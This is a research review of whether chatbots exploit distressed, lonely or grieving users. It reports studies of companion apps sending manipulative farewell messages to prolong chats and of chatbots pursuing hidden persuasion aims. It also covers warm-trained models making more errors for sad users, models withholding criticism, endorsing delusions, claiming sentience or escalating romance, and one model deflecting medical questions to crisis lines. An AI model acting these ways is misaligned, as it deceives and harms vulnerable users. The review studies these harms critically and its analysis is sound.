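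| Pretended to hold the person back | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressed for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complained that the person was leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Said that it needed the person | 0.93 | 42 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to a 14-fold increase in messages. The ratio is large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye sent hardly any. In absolute terms, people who received the hint stayed about 80 seconds longer and sent three or four more messages.

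Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect in the researchers' statistical analysis. For all five manipulative replies, anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people wrote brief complaints. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The reply in which the companion said it needed the person was the least effective of the five, which counts against the earlier suggestion that a chatbot could keep a user from leaving by describing how lonely it would be without her. But these people had used the companion for 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on a closer relationship.

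The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75%, the person repeated that they wanted to go, and in 43%, they answered politely, sometimes reassuring the companion. These replies look more like compliance than persuasion. The experiment measured engagement, so a message like "stop being creepy" counted even if the person accepted nothing the chatbot said.

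According to the HBS AI Institute account, curiosity was less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they perceived a manipulative intent. The hint may be hard to recognise as a threat, though. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read a single exchange. They rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined to stop using the app or warn others about it. Replies that pretended to restrain the person or expressed neediness did put people off.

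In an experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. This suggests that curiosity doesn't require a bond with the chatbot, but neither period resembles months of nightly conversation. Extra time talking isn't harmful in itself, but for a lonely person it could mean less sleep or a missed call to a friend, and it gives a system with a hidden aim more opportunities to pursue it.

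### Who was susceptible

Sabour and colleagues detected no association between harmful changes of preference and participants' emotional stability, a personality trait that reflects how easily a person becomes anxious or upset. In the emotional scenarios, the estimated effect of one extra point of emotional stability was 0.00 on a scale where −1 is a harmful change and 1 is a beneficial one.

The analysis is not good evidence that anxious people resist manipulation as well as calm people, because it estimated a single effect of emotional stability across all three chatbots, including the neutral one. If anxious people followed any chatbot's advice more readily, they would do better than others with the neutral chatbot and worse with the manipulative ones, and the two differences would partly cancel out. To find out whether anxious people were easier to manipulate, the researchers needed to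 estimate the effect separately for each chatbot.

The estimate was also imprecise. Its 95% interval ran from about −0.06 to 0.06 per point, so two people four points apart on the trait could differ by up to about a quarter of a point on the outcome. That quarter point would matter, since talking to the chatbot with only a hidden aim lowered the outcome by 0.45. The questionnaire had only two questions about emotional stability. A measure of personality would also miss temporary emotions, such as the terror a usually calm person can feel on the day of a diagnosis.

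Two other characteristics may have mattered. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful changes in the financial scenarios, and people who felt more bound by social obligations did better in the emotional ones. But the researchers estimated 27 effects of personal characteristics and circumstances in each type of scenario, 54 in all. Only these two were statistically significant at the 5% level, and we would expect two or three by chance alone. The self-esteem finding therefore needs confirmation before anyone treats low self-esteem as a sign of vulnerability.

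Google DeepMind found clear differences between countries, mostly between India and the other two. Participants in India were more willing to make commitments on public policy and health, although fewer became surer of their existing beliefs. These results compare whole national samples and don't show whether emotional states matter, but they suggest that findings about susceptibility in one population may not apply to another.

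PUPPET came closest to the opening case of the lonely user. Its list included a question like hers, and participants who chose it rated the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. But they could have chosen the question out of curiosity, so their choice doesn't show that they were lonely. Agreeing with the statement also isn't necessarily a mistake, since an AI system can provide some support without being a good replacement for friends.

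The trials often left out the people most relevant to the question. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness because taking part might have distressed them. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme subjects such as self-harm for similar reasons. Akbulut and colleagues did not study conversations about mental health, companionship or romance, and left manipulation of vulnerable people to future research.

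No published trial seems to have measured or induced distress, stress, loneliness or fatigue in people before a chatbot tried to change their beliefs, and then tested whether that state made the chatbot more persuasive. One may exist in the medical or psychological literature, perhaps described in other terms. Three experiments on emotional support include some parts of this design.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people recalled an emotional experience and then spent five minutes discussing it with a chatbot or another person. The researchers measured whether the conversation changed participants' beliefs about sharing emotions with AI. According to the paper's full title, it shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen to talk to an AI system. But the chatbot was instructed to be supportive and was not arguing for anything. Participants may have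 changed their minds because they felt heard, which is a good reason to revise an opinion about whether a chatbot can listen.

*From Dyads to Groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people recalled a personal problem that had caused a particular negative emotion and rated how strongly they felt six emotions. Asking people to recall such a problem is a workable way to make them mildly upset before they talk to an AI. The experiment then compared support from one chatbot with support from several and asked people how well supported they felt. It did not test whether their beliefs changed.

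*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared how much 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable users of a companion chatbot felt that it had affected their social lives. The researchers assessed vulnerability by loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and number of mental health conditions. They did not measure beliefs, and even if they had, groups of this size could have revealed only a very large difference in persuasion.

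### How many people a trial of distress would need

In the invented four-group comparison near the start of this report, distress added 3 points to the chatbot's effect. A real trial would need many participants to detect a difference that small.

Suppose that individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points and that each group contains n people. The extra effect of distress combines four group averages, each of which is slightly wrong by chance. The standard error, which measures how far the combined result typically misses the true value, is:

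√(4 × 20² ÷ n) = 40 ÷ √n

For a result to be statistically significant, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers usually also want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, they have an 80% chance of getting a significant result. That requires the true effect to be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. For an effect of 3 points:

n = (2.8 × 40 ÷ 3)² ≈ 1,400

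The trial would therefore need about 1,400 people in each group, or 5,600 altogether. The table shows how the numbers change with the size of the extra effect.

| Extra effect of distress (points) | People per group | Total in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,600 | 50,200 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| 5 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 125 | 500 |

A standard deviation of 20 is realistic. With PUPPET's standard deviation of about 22, detecting a 3-point effect would require about 1,700 people per group. Adjusting for each person's first rating, as the larger persuasion trials do, would reduce that number.

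Other practical problems would increase the number of participants needed. If a sad film upset only half of its viewers and had no effect on the rest, a 3-point effect among those it upset would average 1.5 points across the whole group. Detecting that would take four times as many people, about 5,600 per group. Researchers would also have to contact people again to find out whether the new beliefs outlast the distress. If a fifth of them did not reply, each group would have to start with 1,750 people to keep 1,400.

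Showing that the chatbot used a person's distress would require two more groups, one calm and one distressed, who talked to a chatbot that could not respond to their feelings. With 1,400 people in each of six groups, the total would be 8,400, which is fewer than Google DeepMind recruited for its nine experiments and about a ninth of the number in the largest British trial of political persuasion.

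The main obstacle is ethical, because researchers would have to upset thousands of people, or recruit people who were already upset, and then try to manipulate them. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes settings, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where users might be more susceptible. A first trial could reduce the risk by having the chatbot argue only for claims that are true or harmless, such as an unfamiliar fact about sleep. It could still measure whether distress makes people easier to persuade, although it might underestimate how much they would resist a claim that could hurt them.

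## Tests of how chatbots respond to distressed users

Researchers can test how chatbots respond to distress without upsetting anyone by writing the user's messages themselves. In one set of tests, models trained to sound warm made more factual mistakes when the messages expressed sadness. In another, ordinary models held back more criticism when the messages expressed loneliness. Nobody had instructed the models to do either. Some results point the other way. All of these tests measure only what a model writes, so they don't show whether a distressed person would believe it.

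### Whether a chatbot needs to detect emotion

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models are getting better at detecting emotions from people's wording and past conversations. Its own experiments didn't measure this, because the researchers told the models how the user felt. Most of the other tests in this section also state the emotion. All of these tests use text, so they can't measure how well a model would notice exhaustion in someone's voice. Detecting emotions hardly matters in many conversations, because the user says she is lonely or the app has stored this from an earlier chat.

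Detection also matters less if a chatbot can persuade people without considering their state of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's model o3 and human volunteers each tried to persuade another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Theory of mind means understanding what other people know and want. Each proposal would affect three things, such as public trust in AI, and the target knew only some of the effects. Revealing two particular facts would win over a target who weighed the facts rationally, but revealing everything would not. So it helped to find out what the target already knew and cared about. In some games the researchers showed the persuader this information, and in others the persuader had to ask for it.

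The table shows how often the persuader won.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that responded only to facts | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot that responded only to facts | Displayed | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | Displayed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
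| Person with their own values | Displayed | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to question the bot, it won no more often than chance. With human targets, it did at least as well as the human persuaders, although it averaged less than one question per game in the hidden games. It gave human targets about twice as many facts as the human persuaders did, which fits the earlier evidence that chatbots persuade by making many claims. Human targets also volunteered information that the bot would not have given.

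A chatbot can therefore persuade someone without first working out what she knows and wants, but it may do better if she tells it. With people who used their own values, o3 won more than twice as often when it could see this information. But that comparison covers only 41 games, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded fewer games. The experiments also concerned knowledge and values, not emotions. o3 dates from April 2025, and a newer model might plan better. In the PUPPET experiment, models could partly predict how much a person's belief would change.

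A chatbot exploits a user's emotional state in the full sense only if its replies depend on that emotion. Training can make replies depend on emotion without the model planning it.

### Training models to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how making a model friendlier affects its accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then used the rewritten replies to train GPT-4o itself and four models that anyone can download and adapt, including Llama.

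Each original model and its warm version answered the same questions. The original models got 4% to 35% of them wrong, depending on the task, and the warm versions did worse on all four tasks.

| Task | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

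The average rise was an estimated 7.43 points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and AI models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise was below 10 points on each of the four tasks.

The researchers then added to each question a sentence that expressed an emotion, described the user's relationship with the model, or indicated how much was at stake. This table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

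| Added to the question | Gap between warm and original models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |

Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, so sadness seems to account for most of the effect of emotion. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), compared the 11.9 points with a baseline of 6.8 and reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap. The 6.8 figure seems to be a simple average of the four tasks. The later version uses the 7.43 points from the statistical model, which makes the increase 60%.

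Ibrahim and colleagues also added false beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user asks for the capital of France and says she thinks it is London. The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. A false belief alone therefore widened the gap, and emotion added only about one point on average. That average includes anger and happiness, so it may understate the effect of sadness.

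### Whether warmth caused the errors

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

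The most informative check was to retrain three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, brief and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Instructing the original models to be warm, without retraining them, also increased errors in some tests. The effect was smaller and less consistent than that of retraining for warmth, though it reached 14 points for one model when the user stated a false belief.

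Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the drop in accuracy came from the training conversations rather than the added warmth. They trained three small models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, leaving the replies unchanged or rewriting them to be warm. Training on the unchanged replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Llama-8b's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. A DeepSeek model's accuracy on trivia fell from 49% to 35% with the unchanged replies but only to 44% with the warm ones.

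Both teams may be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues tested only small models, which retraining may damage more easily, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold check on only three larger ones. A cold style might also have improved accuracy enough to hide some damage from the retraining. But the objection does not explain why sadness in particular widened the gap, since the training data stayed the same whatever the user wrote.

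Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions and gave them to two models, each in its original form and in two retrained versions. In all six cases, the remarks made the models more honest, by 5 to 24 percentage points, on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The remarks also slightly reduced sycophancy, though even the best version still gave the sycophantic answer more than 86% of the time.

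Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six cases. The original Llama-8b's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. Such a referral could leave a frightened person without information she needed, though it would not give her a false belief. In the original Llama-8b, the remarks expressing desperation produced both the largest gains in honesty and the largest falls in medical accuracy.

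### Agreement without a hidden aim

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and accuracy might conflict. Human conversation contains many white lies and softened truths, which models may learn along with the friendly tone. People who rate replies during training may also prefer a comforting answer to a correct one. Either way, a model could learn to agree with sad users without anyone intending it.

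This differs from the trials in which a chatbot given a hidden aim steered people towards an option the researchers had picked. A sycophantic model tends to agree with the user, so it can strengthen a belief she already holds but is poorly suited to giving her a particular new one. The warm models' extra mistakes on ordinary questions could also give her new false beliefs, though nobody would have chosen those beliefs in advance.

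The two become harder to distinguish once a company knows what its model does. If agreeing with sad users keeps them talking and paying, the company has a reason not to change the model's behavior. Li and colleagues go further and describe models as strategically adjusting their replies to sustain engagement, but their experiments did not measure engagement or show that the models had such a strategy.

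### Holding back criticism

Li and colleagues tested seven models, without extra warmth training, on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each model first commented on the post as an account of somebody else's behaviour, then replied to the same post as a message from the user. When a model had judged the behaviour wrong, it left that judgement out of its reply to the user between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama-70b) of the time.

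In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been unpleasant at college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. When a model judged the story as someone else's, it called the behaviour highly unethical. When it replied to the juror directly, it mentioned that jurors should be impartial. After the researchers told it that the user had been feeling sad, it wrote that a sense of satisfaction was understandable.

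Part of the difference between how the model judged strangers and how it replied to users may come from the instructions. The researchers asked the model to comment on the stranger's behaviour but sent the user's post without asking for an evaluation. The effect of emotion doesn't have this problem, because the prompts for users differed only in what the model was told about their feelings.

Telling the models that the user had been lonely increased the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Loneliness added only about 5 points more than joy, so much of the effect may come from mentioning any emotion at all.

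In a test using 400 posts that expressed unpopular opinions, users' unpleasant emotions mostly made models evasive. The models changed the subject or wrote only about the user's feelings instead of endorsing the opinion. Among posts GPT-4o had disagreed with when they were presented as a stranger's, user distress raised the share of replies that took no position by 58 percentage points, but there were fewer than 40 such posts. Claude hardly reacted to a background note about the user's mood, but it withheld criticism of users' behaviour 16 percentage points more often when they told it about their distress themselves.

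An evasive reply isn't necessarily bad, since a friend might comfort someone first and raise an objection the next day. The experiment looked at a single reply, so it doesn't show whether the models would have raised their objections later. If they never did, a lonely user could take their silence as agreement and become more confident in an idea that a blunter answer would have made her question.

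### Pressure over several messages

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 invented scenarios. Another language model played a user who insisted, cited personal experience or pushed back over five messages. Some of the simulated users described humiliation, anxiety or self-doubt, but the benchmark did not compare them with calm users making the same claims. The sycophantic failures appeared after the first reply in 94% of cases, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

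The researchers scored sycophancy separately from how well each model acknowledged the user's feelings. They also compared ordinary instructions with instructions that put accuracy first and instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth. The table gives the failure rates for two of the models.

| Model and instructions | Sycophancy | Ignoring or misrepresenting feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
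| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A few paragraphs of instructions removed more than half of the models' sycophancy without making their responses colder. However, Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted those instructions to do well on their own scoring system, so the instructions might work less well elsewhere. When possible, they also picked scenarios that another model had failed, so the percentages overstate how often the problem would occur in everyday use.

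A cold reply also has risks, because a distressed user who feels dismissed might ignore a correct answer or switch to a companion app that agrees with them.

### Delusions in simulated and replayed conversations

Several benchmarks test whether models encourage delusions, false beliefs held firmly despite strong evidence against them. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models in 16 simulated cases of 12 turns each and scored whether they confirmed the delusion, helped with something harmful or suggested that the user seek help. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two versions of ChatGPT. Human readers noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and asked the user to stay with it. They found GPT-5 clearer about being a machine, but it sometimes kept entertaining delusional ideas when it could have ended the discussion.

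In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 16 behaviours, four of which concerned delusions.

The original replies showed these delusion-related behaviours 86% of the time on average, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. This gap overstates the improvement because the researchers had selected passages where the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, its rate was 50%. The fall from 50% to 16% is a fairer measure of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

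Progress has also been uneven. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 32%. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that OpenAI later reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. Among other companies' models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 64% and a version of Grok 4.20 had a rate of 70%. GPT-5.4 discouraged users from self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, up from 25% in the original conversations.

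Longer conversations made some of these problems worse. When the researchers included 350 earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviours by about 4 points, even after allowing for how the chatbot had behaved earlier in the conversation. Someone who keeps returning to the same chat may therefore get worse replies than a short safety test would suggest.

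The test has some weaknesses. The model that checked the replies matched human judgements only 78% of the time, and the users never saw or answered the new replies. All the passages came from harmful conversations, so the test can't show whether the users' distress caused the bad replies or a calm person with the same ideas would have received them too.

### From a wrong answer to a changed belief

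None of these tests measured what distressed people believed after reading a reply, and a person might ignore a wrong answer, check it or argue with it. *AI Psychosis* (2026) used language models to imitate Reddit users in conversations with chatbots and tested whether delusional language increased over time. But the imitations show only what a model predicts such users would write.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. It adds that how sycophancy shapes beliefs is still unclear. The earlier research did not study people in distress separately.

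Distress could lead to more false beliefs by changing a chatbot's replies, even if it has no effect on people's judgement. Suppose 100 sad people each ask a warm model a question, and it gives 12 more wrong answers than the original model would. If a third of the people who received a wrong answer believed it, four more people would be misinformed.

If a trial let distressed and calm people talk freely to an ordinary chatbot, the distressed group might change their beliefs more because they were easier to persuade, or because the chatbot challenged them less. To separate these explanations, researchers could show some people in each group replies the chatbot had written for a distressed user, and show the others replies it had written for a calm one.

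## Records and reports of distressed people using chatbots

Some people who were grieving, lonely or short of sleep have come to hold false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots that kept agreeing with them. Their chat logs and medical records show what they wrote or did after reading the chatbot's replies, which tests of models leave out. However, most of these records come from people who sought help or reported harm, so the records can't show how common such episodes are. They also seldom show whether the chatbot caused the belief or agreed with one that was already forming.

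### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed figures from a developer. The company worked with clinicians to define signs of serious trouble, then estimated how many ChatGPT users showed them. The signs included psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions or hallucinations, and mania, a state of extreme energy in which people may hardly sleep.

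| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of them is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. We can't add the three groups together, because some people showed more than one sign.

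These estimates are uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that detects 80% of them finds 400 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, it adds about 300 people, for a total of 700, or 0.07%. More than 40% of the people flagged would then not have these signs. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but did not publish error rates with its estimates, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

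The figures also leave out milder distress, such as loneliness or exhaustion, which is probably far more common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week, and Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, concern emotional support, advice or companionship. None of these figures measures how many people changed a belief.

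### Facebook and insecure teenagers

A company that can count its distressed users may also be able to single them out, a worry that predates ChatGPT. In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook told advertisers that it could identify when teenagers felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost.

Facebook called the report misleading and said it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said a researcher had done the analysis, using anonymous, aggregated data, to help marketers understand how people express themselves. According to Facebook, the analysis was never used to target advertisements, but it admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review. The episode is evidence that a company saw commercial interest in young people's insecurity, but not that anyone exploited it.

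### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, collected 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. The logs came from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or from their families. Some participants answered a survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that chatbots have harmed them. All of the logs in the study showed signs of delusions because the researchers left out those that didn't.

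The team read samples of the logs and wrote definitions of 28 things that a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing loneliness or claiming to be conscious. A language model then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well it fitted each definition. To check the results, people on the team coded 560 messages themselves. The model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. If both had assigned their labels at random, at the same overall rates, they would have agreed about 48.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

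(0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57.

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, so this is moderate agreement. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more (0.61 on a similar measure). The model's accuracy also varied a lot between behaviours.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, according to the model | Checked examples that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
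| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

If we multiply each share by the proportion that people confirmed, affirmation falls from 65% to about 54% of messages, and grand significance falls from 37.5% to about 12%. Both corrections are rough because they depend on few messages, but the evidence is clearly better for frequent affirmation than for grand significance. The paper also combines several behaviours into one measure of sycophancy, which it reports as more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. That measure includes summaries, which aren't necessarily flattering.

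Sixteen of the 19 participants wrote at least five messages about feeling alone or disconnected, and human raters confirmed nine of the ten examples they checked. Fifteen mentioned a mental disorder of their own at least five times, though raters confirmed only six of ten examples. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether these people were lonelier than other heavy users, or whether their chat logs contained more affirmation than a contented person's would.

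Two people supplied almost half of the messages in the logs, and most of the conversations with an identifiable model involved GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. The logs may therefore be weak evidence of how current chatbots respond.

### What came before the delusions

Many of the conversations began with ordinary tasks. One person was writing a screenplay and became attached to a character the chatbot played, while another asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, heard similar accounts from nine interviewees. Participants often started with practical work and moved on to emotional support or intense collaboration. Some came to treat the chatbot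 as an intellectual authority, and some lost sleep.

In the Stanford logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times their usual level. The odds that it would imply it was sentient were 3.9 times higher than usual. Users were less likely than usual to express delusions in those messages. Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as long after a romantic message. Unlike the experiment on companion apps' farewell messages, the Stanford study did not control what the chatbot wrote, so romance may have prolonged the conversations or been more common in long ones.

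Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people to examine whose delusional messages tended to come first. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages that both sides have already sent. In simplified form:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + effect of the chatbot's earlier ones + effect of the user's earlier ones

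Each earlier message counts for less as the conversation continues. The table converts the average effects into multiples of the odds.

| Earlier delusional messages | Next message | Odds multiplied by | Turns until half of one message's effect has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's | Chatbot's | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| User's | User's | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot's | User's | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| User's | Chatbot's | 1.3 | 0.5 |

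A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that soon faded. Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot's influence on users as longer-lasting, but each of its delusional messages lost half its effect in less than one turn. The influence built up because the chatbot kept sending such messages. Its own earlier delusional messages best predicted that it would send more, so a chatbot can sustain a false belief by staying consistent with what it has already said.

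Leaving the chatbot's influence on the user out of the model made its predictions significantly worse. This doesn't prove that the chatbot changed anyone's mind. If a man spent an evening discussing faster-than-light travel and asked for a recipe the next morning, delusional messages from both sides would cluster in the evening. Each side's messages would then help predict the other's, even if neither side influenced the other. The study also coded what users wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

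### A bereaved woman and her brother

In 2025, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, led by Joseph Pierre, published one of the best-documented cases, that of a 26-year-old woman they had treated. They could compare her medical history with her chat logs. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and an attention disorder, but she had never been psychotic. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that she had worked on large language models. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

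After about 36 hours without sleep, she began to ask GPT-4o whether her brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The idea was hers, and the chatbot at first warned that it could not replace him and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. But as she kept asking through another sleepless night, it listed traces of him online and said that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. It also told her that she was "not crazy" and was "at the edge of something".

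Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors gave her an antipsychotic and withheld the stimulant, and her delusions were gone when she left a week later. She later stopped taking the antipsychotic, went back to the stimulant and started using ChatGPT again. Three months after the first episode, when she had again slept badly, the delusions returned and she went back into hospital.

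This case has most of what the claim about exploitation requires. She was grieving and exhausted, the chatbot's reassurance directly addressed her grief, and her belief lasted beyond the conversation. But sleep loss and stimulants, which were present in both episodes, can each contribute to psychosis without a chatbot. Her recovery doesn't separate the causes either, because treatment changed her medicine, her sleep and her access to ChatGPT at about the same time.

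### Three weeks of invented mathematics

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, was not in obvious distress when his episode began. In August 2025, *The New York Times* analysed the full transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. That May, after watching a video with his son, he had asked it to explain pi. When he remarked that mathematics seemed to take too flat a view of the world, the chatbot praised his insight and began to build a theory around it. His idea was vague, and most of the false claims came from the chatbot, including the claim that their work could break the encryption that protects the internet.

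Brooks asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and the chatbot kept telling him it was. He ate and slept less and wrote to government agencies to warn them. After about 300 hours of chatting over three weeks, he described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false. He then confronted ChatGPT, which said it had misled him. Asking Gemini may have helped him more than asking ChatGPT again in the same chat because Gemini had no earlier endorsements of the theory to stay consistent with.

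The transcript shows what each side wrote. In November 2025 Brooks sued OpenAI, in one of seven lawsuits that two American legal groups organised. His complaint also alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT preyed on his vulnerabilities and that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite warnings that it was manipulative. The transcript alone can't prove these allegations. OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing the lawsuits. It has since reported that a court brought a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT together in a single California proceeding.

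People can keep believing a chatbot after one of its predictions proves false. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer who went to a beach near Los Angeles to meet a fellow writer called Aven, who never came. Small told NPR that ChatGPT had promised her the meeting, and that she later went to a second one it had arranged, where again nobody came. Her account suggests that a chatbot can explain away its own failures, although her case relies more on memory than the other two do.

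### What medical records show

Medical records include people who never contacted a journalist or a support group. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for notes that mentioned AI, kept only those of patients diagnosed with psychosis, and read the remaining notes. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of everyone whose records were searched.

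The researchers say this agrees with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. The resemblance means little, since one figure counts patients over more than three years and the other counts messages. Many clinicians probably never asked about chatbots, so 28 is likely an undercount. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of records from nearly 54,000 patients in Denmark. Chatbots seemed mainly to have worsened delusions. Moore and colleagues put the number of patients the search identified at 38, about 0.07%, or five times the Vanderbilt rate.

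The Vanderbilt researchers also classified the chatbot's role. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and brought on new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. In six others, AI had become the subject of the delusion. The researchers worked from clinicians' notes rather than chat logs, so they often had to rely on someone else's view of what had happened.

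Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned harmless uses of AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis are particularly vulnerable. The difference could also arise because clinicians ask more about recent events when somebody becomes psychotic for the first time. People having a first episode weren't necessarily well before it, since 25 of the 28 had already taken psychiatric medicine.

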